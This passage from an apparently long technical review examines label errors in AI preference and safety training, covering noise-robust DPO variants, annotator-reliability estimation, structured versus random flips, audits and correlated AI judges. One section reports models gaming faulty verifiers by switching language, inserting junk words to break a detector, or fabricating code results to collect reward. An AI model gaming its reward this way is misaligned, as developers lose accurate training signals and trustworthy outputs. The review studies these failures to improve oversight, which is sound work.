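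The effect on the answers themselves was less consistent. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback at 40% flips, an AI judge preferred FA-DPO's answers to those of the starting model 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.25% for ROPO and 64.35% for plain DPO. That is a much smaller lead than the accuracy figures suggest. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a large gap between the better and worse answers, FA-DPO's win rate was 78.6% and the next best method's was 54.1%.

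These experiments show that a method can recover from concentrated errors if it has features that predict where the errors are. They don't test whether such features exist for real mistakes, because the simulation generated the flips from the kinds of features FA-DPO was built to use, with the same kind of formula.

The threshold also makes the errors unusually regular, because the true flip rate is 100% for pairs above it and 0% for pairs below it. Such errors are easy to reverse once someone knows which pairs they affect, whereas judges who are wrong 60% of the time leave much weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues also removed pairs with nearly equal scores from UltraFeedback before adding the flips, so the method seldom had to distinguish errors from close judgments.

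Only the runs with no added flips test natural errors. In those runs, FA-DPO, now with all its features, ranked test pairs from UltraFeedback more accurately than the alternatives did, but its win rate of 66.85% was slightly below plain DPO's 67.0%.

None of the features measures whether a harm is subtle. For example, a dangerous dose doesn't make an answer longer or its wording less predictable. If the plain and subtle harms in the invented data had similar features, FA-DPO would estimate a flip rate of about 10% for both. Its target for the subtle harms would then be a 37.5% preference for the safer answer, the same as with other corrections that use that rate.

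The reward margin might separate the two kinds of harm, since ordinary DPO gives the subtle ones a smaller margin. But if the warm-up lasts long enough for the model to match the labels, it will prefer the harmful answer on the subtle pairs 60% of the time. That would fit the labels without any flips, so the flip model would have no errors to detect.

As with filtering, the outcome could be better if the model still preferred the safer answer on subtle harms when the warm-up ended. If the developer also added a feature that marked the affected content, such as whether an answer mentions a dose, FA-DPO could attribute the conflict between the model and the labels to a high flip rate on that content and reverse the labels. The method would need both conditions to correct errors on subtle harms, and nobody seems to have tested it on them.

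### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Some methods estimate an error rate for each annotator instead of each pair. This is easier because an annotator may supply hundreds of labels, while most pairs have only one.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, whose method they later renamed RE-PO. Each annotator k has a reliability η, the probability that a label from k matches the collective preference. Training alternates between judging the labels and learning from them, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation, or EM. If the language model gives a recorded label the probability p, the chance that the label is correct is

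w = p η / [ p η + (1 − p)(1 − η) ]

If an annotator is 90% reliable, a label that the model gives a 20% probability is still probably right (w = 69%), but one that it gives a 5% probability is probably wrong (w = 32%). The language model then trains on both possible labels, with weight w on the annotator's label and 1 − w on the opposite one, and the annotator's reliability is updated to the average w of their labels.

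Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the language model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it already gives the correct clean preference on every pair. Xu and colleagues' second theorem starts from the same kind of assumption. When Cao and colleagues added different amounts of random noise to copies of UltraFeedback, the estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities.

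Their main experiments used data without annotator names, so they treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 28.5% to 35.5% with a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama 3. But with one annotator, the method has a constant flip rate, so these gains provide little evidence about content-dependent errors. Cao and colleagues justify the simplification by observing that a pool of annotators behaves like one annotator with the pool's average reliability, which holds only if the average is the same for every kind of content.

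*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes RGPO (reliability-guided preference optimisation), which needs several labels per pair and estimates reliability before training the language model. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they answer "A", "B" or "tie" when each of these is the true answer. The EM procedure infers the true answers from the current tables, re-estimates the tables from those answers, and repeats. As a result, one annotator who is right 90% of the time can outweigh two who are right 70% of the time.

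RGPO drops pairs whose inferred answer is a tie and weights the others according to how much reliable annotators agree. With the standard setting, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, and a pair on which five equally reliable annotators split three to two has 0.51.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on judgements of helpfulness. One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29% with RGPO, which suggests that voting had produced a winner in many close calls. A Llama 3 model trained with DPO won 46.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, up from 43.7%. Removing the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence instead gave 45.2%. But a Qwen model's score with DPO fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

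Both methods deal well with annotators who click at random or rarely pay attention, but poorly with mistakes that good annotators share. This is because they estimate each annotator's reliability from agreement with the labels they infer to be true, and those inferences come largely from the same annotators.

This can go badly wrong with the pool of annotators described earlier, in which nurses mislabel 5% of the doses and the others 65%. Suppose one nurse and four others label each pair, and all five err independently. The majority will be wrong on about 58% of the doses. If the EM procedure treats the majority labels as true, it will estimate the nurses' reliability at about 91% and the others' at about 94%. The true figures are 96% and 90%, so the procedure ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

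Even knowing the correct reliabilities wouldn't help in this example. A nurse who is right 96% of the time deserves more weight than a colleague who is right 90% of the time, but not enough for the nurse and one other annotator to outvote the remaining three. RGPO's agreement weights would make the problem worse, because an answer that misled all five annotators would receive the largest weight.

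Estimating each annotator's reliability separately for each topic is the obvious remedy, but it requires information that isn't in the labels. With five independent labels per pair, the data on doses would fit two explanations equally well. Either the nurses are right 95% of the time and the others 35%, or the nurses are right 5% of the time and the others 65%. A procedure that starts from the majority vote would probably produce the second explanation, and a method that can reverse an annotator's labels would then reverse the nurses'. To choose the first, a developer would have to know, for example, that nurses are trained to check doses.

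## Experiments comparing structured and random errors

In the tests of FA-DPO, several other methods did little better than guessing when a rule flipped 40% of the labels. Random errors would have caused some of that damage too, because 40% is a high error rate. To measure the effect of the errors' pattern, researchers have to compare structured errors with random ones at the same rate.

### Errors that a model can copy

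Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI made an early comparison of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, to simulate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In an appendix, they held the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed which labels were wrong.

One experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions. The researchers extracted a mid-sized model's internal features for each question and trained simple linear classifiers on them. One classifier, the weak supervisor, could use only some of the features. It learned from 10,000 examples and then labelled another 13,000. A student with access to all the features learned from those labels. Because the student had every feature the supervisor had used, it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor.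 The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped them at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

They also randomly flipped some of one supervisor's labels. The student reached roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips, so it had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

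On other language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared six sets of labels with the same error rate. The errors came from a weak model, from random flips, or from flips aimed at particular examples, such as those with the longest prompts. Results varied widely. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. With a weak model's labels, they often improved at first and then began to copy the errors. They began copying much sooner when the flips were on the longest prompts.

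The last experiment made the wrong labels easier to predict without changing them. The researchers added a sentence to every prompt stating the weak model's answer and asking what the student thought. Without this hint, students recovered about 20% of the gap in accuracy between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. With it, they recovered 0.2%. A loss that encourages the student to trust its own confident predictions normally recovered about 80% of the gap, but only 4.6% with the hint. The damage therefore depends on how easily a model can predict the errors, as well as on which labels are wrong.

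### Structured flips in preference labels

These were classification tasks. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) reports a similar comparison for preferences between clips of simulated robots. A program labeled each pair of clips by their true reward, then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or according to one of eight patterns. The robots learned with RIME, a method that filters out or reverses labels that contradict its reward model's predictions.

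The table gives the average final score for some of the patterns when 30% of the labels were wrong. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Where the errors fell | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Clips with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips that the reward model scored almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A combination of the two patterns | 369 | 295 | 156 |

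Across all eight patterns and four error rates, structured errors led to lower scores than random ones in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but only 11 of 32 on Walker. The individual comparisons are uncertain because each average covers five runs, which often differed by a hundred points or more, and the eight patterns at each error rate share one random baseline. Still, the results don't support the idea that structured errors are always worse.

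One reason is that some structured errors do little harm. Li and colleagues point out that clips with similar movements usually have similar rewards, so confusing them distorts the reward model only slightly. They found a similar result with a real judge, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters that compared images of a pole-balancing task. It mislabelled 45.8% of the pairs, mostly ones whose images looked nearly alike. Training on its labels gave a score of −201, while random flips at the same rate gave −2,237. But a larger judge with a 7% error rate did worse than random flips, at −158 against −22. The researchers had the resources for only one run with each of the larger judges, so that reversal may be due to chance. On a harder task, in which a robot arm moves a football into a goal, no set of labels led to success.

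Length is a more worrying pattern, because a long answer can be much better than a short one. *Learning Where It Matters*, which reported that Dr.DPO could do worse than ordinary DPO, trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on Anthropic's preference data. Its length-dependent flips made the labels lean toward shorter answers. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each trained model ranked correctly:

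| Method and type of flip | None added | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr.DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr.DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO, random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

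With 20% of labels flipped at random, Dr.DPO beats DPO by 1.3 points. When the same share is flipped according to answer length, Dr.DPO trails DPO by 5.1 points and ranks slightly fewer than half the test pairs correctly. This is probably because, once the model has learned to prefer short answers, Dr.DPO discounts correct labels that favour long ones.

*Learning Where It Matters* proposes GAPO (geometric anchor preference optimisation). For each batch of pairs, GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most weakens the batch's preferences as a whole, then gives less weight to the pairs whose preferences weaken most. It did best at every flip rate up to 30% and tied with DPO at 40%. Length-dependent flips still hurt it more than random ones. At a 20% rate, random flips lowered its score by 1.9 points and length-dependent flips lowered it by 8.5.

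It is also unclear whether GAPO works by finding the wrong labels. In a separate check with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were wrong, so most labels in that group were correct. There was no such check for length-dependent flips. DPO's accuracy under those flips was higher when 20% of labels were flipped than when 10% were, so differences of two or three points in this table may mean little.

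Errors on close calls should do less damage than errors that depend on length. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* seems to confirm this by simulating errors in labels that compare the strength of two preferences. A temperature setting controlled how often these errors occurred. As the temperature rose from 1 to 16, the accuracy of the method's two versions rose slightly, from 80.6% to 84.3% and from 67.2% to 69.5%. Win rates against ordinary DPO stayed at 56% for one version and rose from 56% to 59% for the other.

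This evidence is weaker than it looks. Raising the temperature also raises the error rate, and there is no comparison with random flips at the same rate. At a temperature of 16, the paper's formula gives a four-point preference only a 56% chance of keeping its correct label, so errors are no longer limited to close calls. Accuracy is also a poor test of whether the method still works despite the noise, because in a separate experiment the accuracy of one version rose slightly even when random flips had removed all the information from these labels.

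### Errors in automatic rewards

Many models now learn from a verifier, which is a program or another model that marks each answer right or wrong. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, and training favours those with above-average marks. Errors in the marks play the same role as errors in preference labels, and researchers can control them precisely.

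Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to add and subtract decimals. With an accurate verifier, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then introduced errors of different kinds:

| The verifier's error | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors, at rates of 20% and 50% | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
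| Rejected correct answers written in a common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepted wrong answers that were close enough | Levelled off too low |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Levelled off too low |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Fell to nearly zero |

Wrongly rejecting good answers did surprisingly little harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector.

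When the verifier wrongly accepted bad answers, the models could exploit the error. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then got the same mark, so the models had nothing to learn from.

The two keywords had different effects because the model wrote different kinds of answers with each. In the "Certainly" run, it put the word in front of its usual working, while in the "python" run, it wrote code and made up the result. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse than average answers containing a trigger score with an accurate verifier. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse, and common ones with a positive value usually caused a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear before they could do harm.

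In another experiment, the researchers had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, either above or below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted and so lowered the initial error rate, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided errors probably taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low, whereas errors on both sides partly offset each other.

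The error rate rises in these experiments because the model learns to produce answers the verifier gets wrong. The same happens with persuasive mistakes when a developer keeps collecting comparisons of the model's outputs during training. It can't happen when DPO trains on one fixed dataset, so that approach should be safer in this respect.

### Why shared errors add up

The arithmetic experiments show that some patterns of error do much more harm than others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) partly explains why by looking at the direction in which a set of labels moves a model.

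Each answer used in training pushes the model's parameters slightly in some direction, and the update is the sum of these pushes. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B-Base write 16 answers to each of a large set of mathematics problems and kept the 636 problems with both right and wrong answers. They then calculated the update from accurate marks and from marks corrupted in two ways. One version flipped marks at random, while the other used a shared rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right.

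A natural way to compare two updates is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. But even two updates from correct marks don't match perfectly if they come from different problems. For this model, their cosine was 0.84. The researchers therefore split the problems into halves and calculated

alignment = X / √(Y × Z)

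X is the cosine between the corrupted update from one half and the correct update from the other. Y is the cosine between the correct updates from the two halves, and Z is the cosine between the corrupted ones. Dividing X by √(Y × Z) removes the mismatch caused by using different problems. The result estimates the cosine we would get between the correct and corrupted updates with unlimited problems. Because it is a ratio of estimates, it can slightly exceed 1.

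| Marks that were wrong | Alignment with random flips | Alignment with the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Randomly flipping labels preserved the update's direction at every error rate. Flipping them by the shared rule badly distorted the direction at 20%, and at 31% the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. In the other models, alignment with the correct update also fell steadily under the shared rule.

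Random flips at a rate ε multiply the average push by 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which they shrink a preference's distance from 50%. At 20%, the model moves 60% as far in the right direction. The rest of the error consists of pushes in unrelated directions, which mostly cancel. Wilson and colleagues express this with a formula for the length of a sum of n pushes:

length² = n × s² × [ 1 + (n − 1) × ρ ]

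Here s is the typical length of one push (the root mean square) and ρ is the average cosine between pairs of pushes. If ρ is zero, the total grows only with the square root of n, so a hundred times as many errors produce a total ten times as long. If ρ is positive, the total eventually grows in proportion to n.

Even a tiny ρ matters when n is large. The average cosine was 0.008 for the correct pushes and 0.042 to 0.048 for the errors from the shared rule. For random flips it was at most 0.0014, about what a meaningless reward would give. The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical case in which 20% of problems are marked incorrectly and the typical error is as long as the typical correct push. It shows the length of the errors' sideways component as a percentage of the correct update's length.

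| Number of problems | Errors with no common direction (ρ = 0) | Errors with a common direction (ρ = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 45% |

Collecting more data removes random errors but not shared ones. The table also leaves out any part of the errors that directly opposes the correct update. The shared rule must have produced a large opposing component, since errors perpendicular to the correct update can't make the alignment negative on their own.

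However, errors can share a direction without doing much harm. When a publicly available reward model supplied the marks, its errors had an average cosine of 0.054, higher than under the length rule, but the alignment was still 0.982. The size of the errors and which direction they share also matter. When the model voted among its own answers, with more weight on those it was confident about, 23% of the marks were wrong and the alignment was 0.975. A realistic source can therefore have a fairly high error rate and do almost no harm to a single update.

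Small differences may still build up over many updates. Wilson and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by counting its own most common answer as correct. The resulting updates were nearly indistinguishable from updates based on the true answers. But after 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's most common answer on a standard test had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on the true answers. Over nine of the steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would, but the researchers don't think the direction of individual updates explains the gap in accuracy.

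### What carries over to safety preferences

Preference training also adds up the effects of individual labels, so the same arithmetic applies. When DPO starts, the model is identical to its reference and therefore gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being better. This means each label pushes the model equally hard toward the answer marked as better, apart from differences between the pairs.

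In the invented safety data with errors concentrated on subtle harms, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 820 on the plain harms, while wrong labels outnumber correct ones by 20 on the subtle harms. If every pair pushes the model equally hard, the first update will improve its ranking of subtle harms as long as the alignment between plain and subtle pairs is more than 1/41 of the alignment among subtle pairs. This threshold is low, so a model that treats both kinds as examples of harm would begin by learning the right preference on both.

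This might not last. Once the model fits the labels on plain harms, those labels stop changing it, and most of the remaining training signal comes from the subtle harms. If the model can tell the two kinds apart, it will then start to learn the wrong preference. Burns and colleagues saw the same sequence in student models, which first improved on a weak model's labels and then copied its errors. Stopping early might help, but a developer would need some correct labels on subtle harms to know when to stop.

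The finding that false rejections are mostly harmless doesn't carry over directly to preference labels. A verifier can reject a good answer without accepting a bad one, but a flipped preference label always raises the worse answer relative to the better one. False rejections and false acceptances become separate errors again when a reward model trained on such labels scores single answers. The reward model may then overrate some dangerous answers, and a language model can learn to exploit those errors.

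The methods' results aren't on a common scale, but each method can be compared with a simpler alternative on the same test. The methods that rely on the model's own predictions to recognise errors did badly when the model could learn the errors. Dr.DPO went from beating DPO to doing worse than it. The confidence loss had recovered 60 percentage points more of the accuracy gap than ordinary training, but recovered only about four more when the prompt revealed the weak model's answer. In the robot tasks, Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that don't filter labels, and RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. SURF, one of the other three, creates extra labels from its reward model's predictions and often came last on HalfCheetah.

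Adding correct marks from outside worked better. When Egashira and colleagues used the accurate verifier for one step in ten, the runs that had levelled off reached nearly normal accuracy. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate and needed the accurate verifier at every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

It is unclear how closely human safety errors resemble these artificial ones. A model can easily detect length, a keyword or a stated answer. To copy the mistakes of people who overlook dangerous doses, it would have to predict which dangers people overlook. A model with little medical knowledge might be unable to do this, so it could not distinguish the errors from random ones. A more knowledgeable model could recognise both the danger and the features that hide it from a layperson. A model might also predict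 many of the errors from a reassuring tone, without any medical knowledge.

The evidence on whether stronger models copy more errors is mixed. Burns and colleagues expect highly capable models to be very good at imitating human supervisors, but in their experiments the strongest student models copied a weak language model's mistakes less than smaller students did. However, a model trained on human writing may predict human mistakes more easily than a weak model's.

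None of these experiments used human errors on safety pairs. Li and colleagues' comparison using the vision-language judge comes closest to the right design, because it compared a real judge's mistakes with random flips at the same rate. To repeat it for safety, researchers would need pairs with both ordinary judges' labels and reliable expert labels. They could train one model on the ordinary labels and another on the expert labels, with as many labels randomly flipped as the ordinary judges got wrong, then compare how the two models rank subtle harms.

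## Measuring content-dependent error with audits and better judgements

A developer whose labels are 10% wrong needs to know whether the errors are spread evenly, as in case one of the invented safety data, or concentrated on subtle harms, as in case two. The developer can't tell from the labels alone, because different flip rates can produce the same labels. Someone more reliable has to judge some of the pairs again.

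### Auditing by content group

A useful audit is stratified, which means the developer sorts the pairs into groups by content, such as weapons, medication and legal advice, and draws a random sample from each. Experts then pick the safer answer in each sampled pair without seeing the original label or knowing which model wrote which answer. A group's flip rate is the share of its original labels that differ from the experts' choices.

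The developer should choose the groups before looking at the labels. Even if every label has the same 10% chance of being wrong, an auditor who checks 20 groups of 20 pairs has about a 59% chance of finding at least one group with an error rate of 25% or more.

Sorting by subtlety is hard because whoever does the sorting may miss the same dangers as the judges. Sorting by topic is easier, but it can hide a high error rate on subtle harms by mixing them with plain ones. If a medication group contains all 100 subtle harms from case two and 200 of the plain ones, its flip rate is only 23%, even though most labels on the subtle harms are wrong. Experts can help by noting, before they see the original label, whether a layperson could have spotted the harm.

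The direction of the errors also helps identify their cause. Suppose the dangerous answer sounds more reassuring in 70 of the 100 subtle pairs, and judges mislabel 56 of those (80%). In the other 30, the safe answer sounds more reassuring, and judges mislabel four (13%). Judges who were guessing would be wrong about half the time in both sets, so this pattern suggests that tone influenced the labels.

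### How many pairs to check

In a large dataset with the same proportions and error rates as case two, a random audit of 200 pairs will contain about 20 subtle harms. The table compares this audit with a stratified audit of the same size, using the usual approximation for a 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √( f(1 − f) / n ), where n is the number of pairs checked.

| | Random audit | Stratified audit |
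|---|---|---|
| Plain harms checked | 180 | 100 |
| Flip rate on plain harms | 4.4% ± 3.0 points | 4.4% ± 4.0 points |
| Subtle harms checked | 20 | 100 |
| Flip rate on subtle harms | 60% ± 21 points | 60% ± 10 points |
| Overall flip rate | 10% ± 4.2 points | 10% ± 3.7 points |

The random audit can distinguish case two from case one, because 12 wrong labels out of 20 would be extremely unlikely if the true error rate were 10%. But its estimate of the error rate for subtle harms ranges from 39% to 81%, so it can't show whether most of those labels are wrong, which determines whether a model learns the preference backwards.

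The stratified audit barely answers that question. Its approximate range, 50.4% to 69.6%, just excludes 50%, but an exact calculation gives 49.7% to 69.7%, which includes it. The result also depends on which pairs are sampled. If the true error rate is 60%, a sample of 100 will contain 60 or more wrong labels only 54% of the time. A developer who wants an 80% chance of excluding 50% would need to check about 200 subtle pairs.

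The stratified audit finds about 64 wrong labels in 200, or 32%, because it deliberately includes a larger share of subtle harms than the full dataset does. To recover the overall error rate of 10%, the developer has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the full dataset.

### When the experts are wrong or disagree

Experts also make mistakes. If they err independently on a share g of pairs, the audit measures f(1 − g) + (1 − f)g instead of the true flip rate f. With g at 10%, the measured flip rate is 13.5% instead of 4.4% on plain harms, and 58% instead of 60% on subtle harms. Independent mistakes therefore make the two groups look more alike, but they can't move a flip rate from one side of 50% to the other. Mistakes that the experts share with the labellers can do so. If the experts also prefer the dangerous answer in 20 of the 60 mislabelled pairs, the measured rate is 40%,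 and the reversal goes undetected.

Experts may not share a single standard on some content. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 usually considered the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and the third gave weight to cultural context.

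Comparisons might produce better agreement than these ratings did, since differences in how strict raters are overall would matter less. Even so, an audit should use at least two experts per pair and report their disagreements separately, because averaging the experts' judgements into a gold label would count some defensible ones as flips.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how much the choice of judges matters on MultiPref, the helpfulness dataset used to test RGPO. Each comparison has labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha regards this rate as a minimum, because comparisons that are unanimous within each group tend to be easier.

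Yet expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in the dataset identically. The disagreements largely cancelled out in each model's average, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that individual labels are sound.

### Repeats, rewordings and changes of tone

A developer can learn something without experts by showing judges the same material more than once.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
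|---|---|---|
| The same pair, shown to the same judge later | Guessing and unstable opinions | A mistake the judge makes both times |
| The same pair in different words | Judgements that depend on wording | A danger the judge misses in both versions |
| The same advice in a different tone | How far tone changes the choice | How often such pairs occur in the real data |

In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers for personal preference and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for preferences they had first called strong and 59% for slight ones. As with agreement between judges, we can't use the overall rate to separate flips from weak preferences.

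Rewording can expose inconsistencies that repetition misses, as it did with the two reactor prompts. But Ghafouri and colleagues caution that such checks can't find judges who consistently misunderstand the criterion in the same way. Interviewing judges about how they read the instructions would be a better test for that.

To isolate tone, a developer can write one answer with a safe dose and one with a dangerous dose, each in a reassuring and a blunt version, then ask each judge to choose between one version of each answer. If judges chose the dangerous dose 60% of the time when only that answer was reassuring, 35% when the tones matched, and 15% when only the safe answer was reassuring, tone would shift their choices by 45 percentage points. The 35% figure would show that judges have some ability to recognise the danger, whereas a figure near 50% would suggest they have none. An expert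 needs to check the rewritten answers, because removing a warning to make an answer sound friendlier also makes it less safe.

### Experts, rules and time

Once an audit has found the problem content, the obvious remedy is to have experts relabel it. In case two, if the experts have a 5% error rate, relabelling the 100 pairs with subtle harms would lower the overall error rate from 10% to 4.5%. Relabelling 100 random pairs would lower it only to 9.5%. If the developer can identify only the medication group, relabelling all 300 of its pairs would lower the rate to about 4.6%, but would take three times the work.

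Explicit rules cost less. Oesterling and colleagues recommend clarifying a policy where its wording causes disagreement, and training raters better where they have misread the task. But a layperson can't apply a rule against dangerous doses without knowing which doses are dangerous. Annotators for *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, received the relevant rule with every item. Their judgements matched the dataset's AI-generated labels 88.1% of the time on simple requests but only 72.6% on responses. Nobody judged the same items without the rule, so its effect is unknown.

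Detailed scoring rules may make judgements worse. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to assess AI-written legal work of three intended quality levels. The lawyers put the higher-quality work first in 66.9% of judgements when they compared two documents, and in 54.2% when they scored each one against a list of criteria. Comparing also took less than half the time. The documents differed in general quality, though, and a lawyer looking for one hidden error might benefit more from a checklist.

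Another option is to ask about safety separately. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's preference whenever they had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This noticeably changed the model ranking. The method corrects choices in which someone knowingly gave up safety for another quality, but not sincere mistakes.

The evidence for giving annotators more time is weaker than one might expect. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse movements to follow how people read pairs of answers. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, but long reading times with lower agreement. Hard pairs probably take longer and cause more disagreement, so the study doesn't show that extra time hurts, but it does suggest that time spent is a poor measure of care.

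### Help from AI

AI assistance works better when it supplies evidence rather than a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people checked factual claims on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence improved their accuracy when the AI's conclusion was right and did not reduce it when the conclusion was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict led people to follow its mistakes.

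As the pool of raters gained practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of claims rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence then no longer helped them, and the full AI output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found fewer opportunities for people to correct an AI. It compared more than 420 lay raters with GPT-5-mini on tasks including factual questions, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers on items where it was unsure, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points if the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points if it was wrong.

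On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether it was right. A system that sends people only low-confidence cases would therefore miss many errors they might catch. The raters weren't experts, and experts might have corrected more.

Debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers, has produced mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. A one-round debate in *Human-AI Complementarity* didn't improve people's accuracy.

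### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

Replacing people with AI judges helps only if the AI judges are right where people go wrong. Jha tested three open-weight models on MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found the opposite on 1,600 summaries. One AI judge's scores correlated with three experts' scores at 0.43 to 0.61, and hardly at all with five crowdworkers' scores. A judge's rate of agreement with humans is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports which humans it was compared with.

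AI judges share many errors with one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the average correlation ρ between judges' errors and converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / [ 1 + (n − 1)ρ ]

They tested several panels on 300 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
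|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five open-weight models | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The three frontier judges came from different companies, yet their majority vote was slightly less accurate than the average judge. On general preference pairs, the same three reached 92% accuracy, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.56.

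Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right appears to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference labels at random and found little change, but they report this check for the open-weight panel. The effect should be larger for accurate judges, because wrong reference labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

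Other panels show similar dependence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. *JABER* (2026) points to shared model families, training data and prompts as possible causes. But Hossain and colleagues found no consistent evidence that judges from the same family or with the same style of prompt shared more errors than others.

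AI judges are also sensitive to presentation. Jha's three judges reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the answers swapped places. A developer can easily measure this effect, and remove much of it, by asking in both orders. Finding dangers that every judge misses still requires trusted labels, so AI judges are more useful for suggesting which pairs to audit than for supplying gold labels. The audit must also include pairs on which the judges all agree.

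### Using comparisons to correct examples

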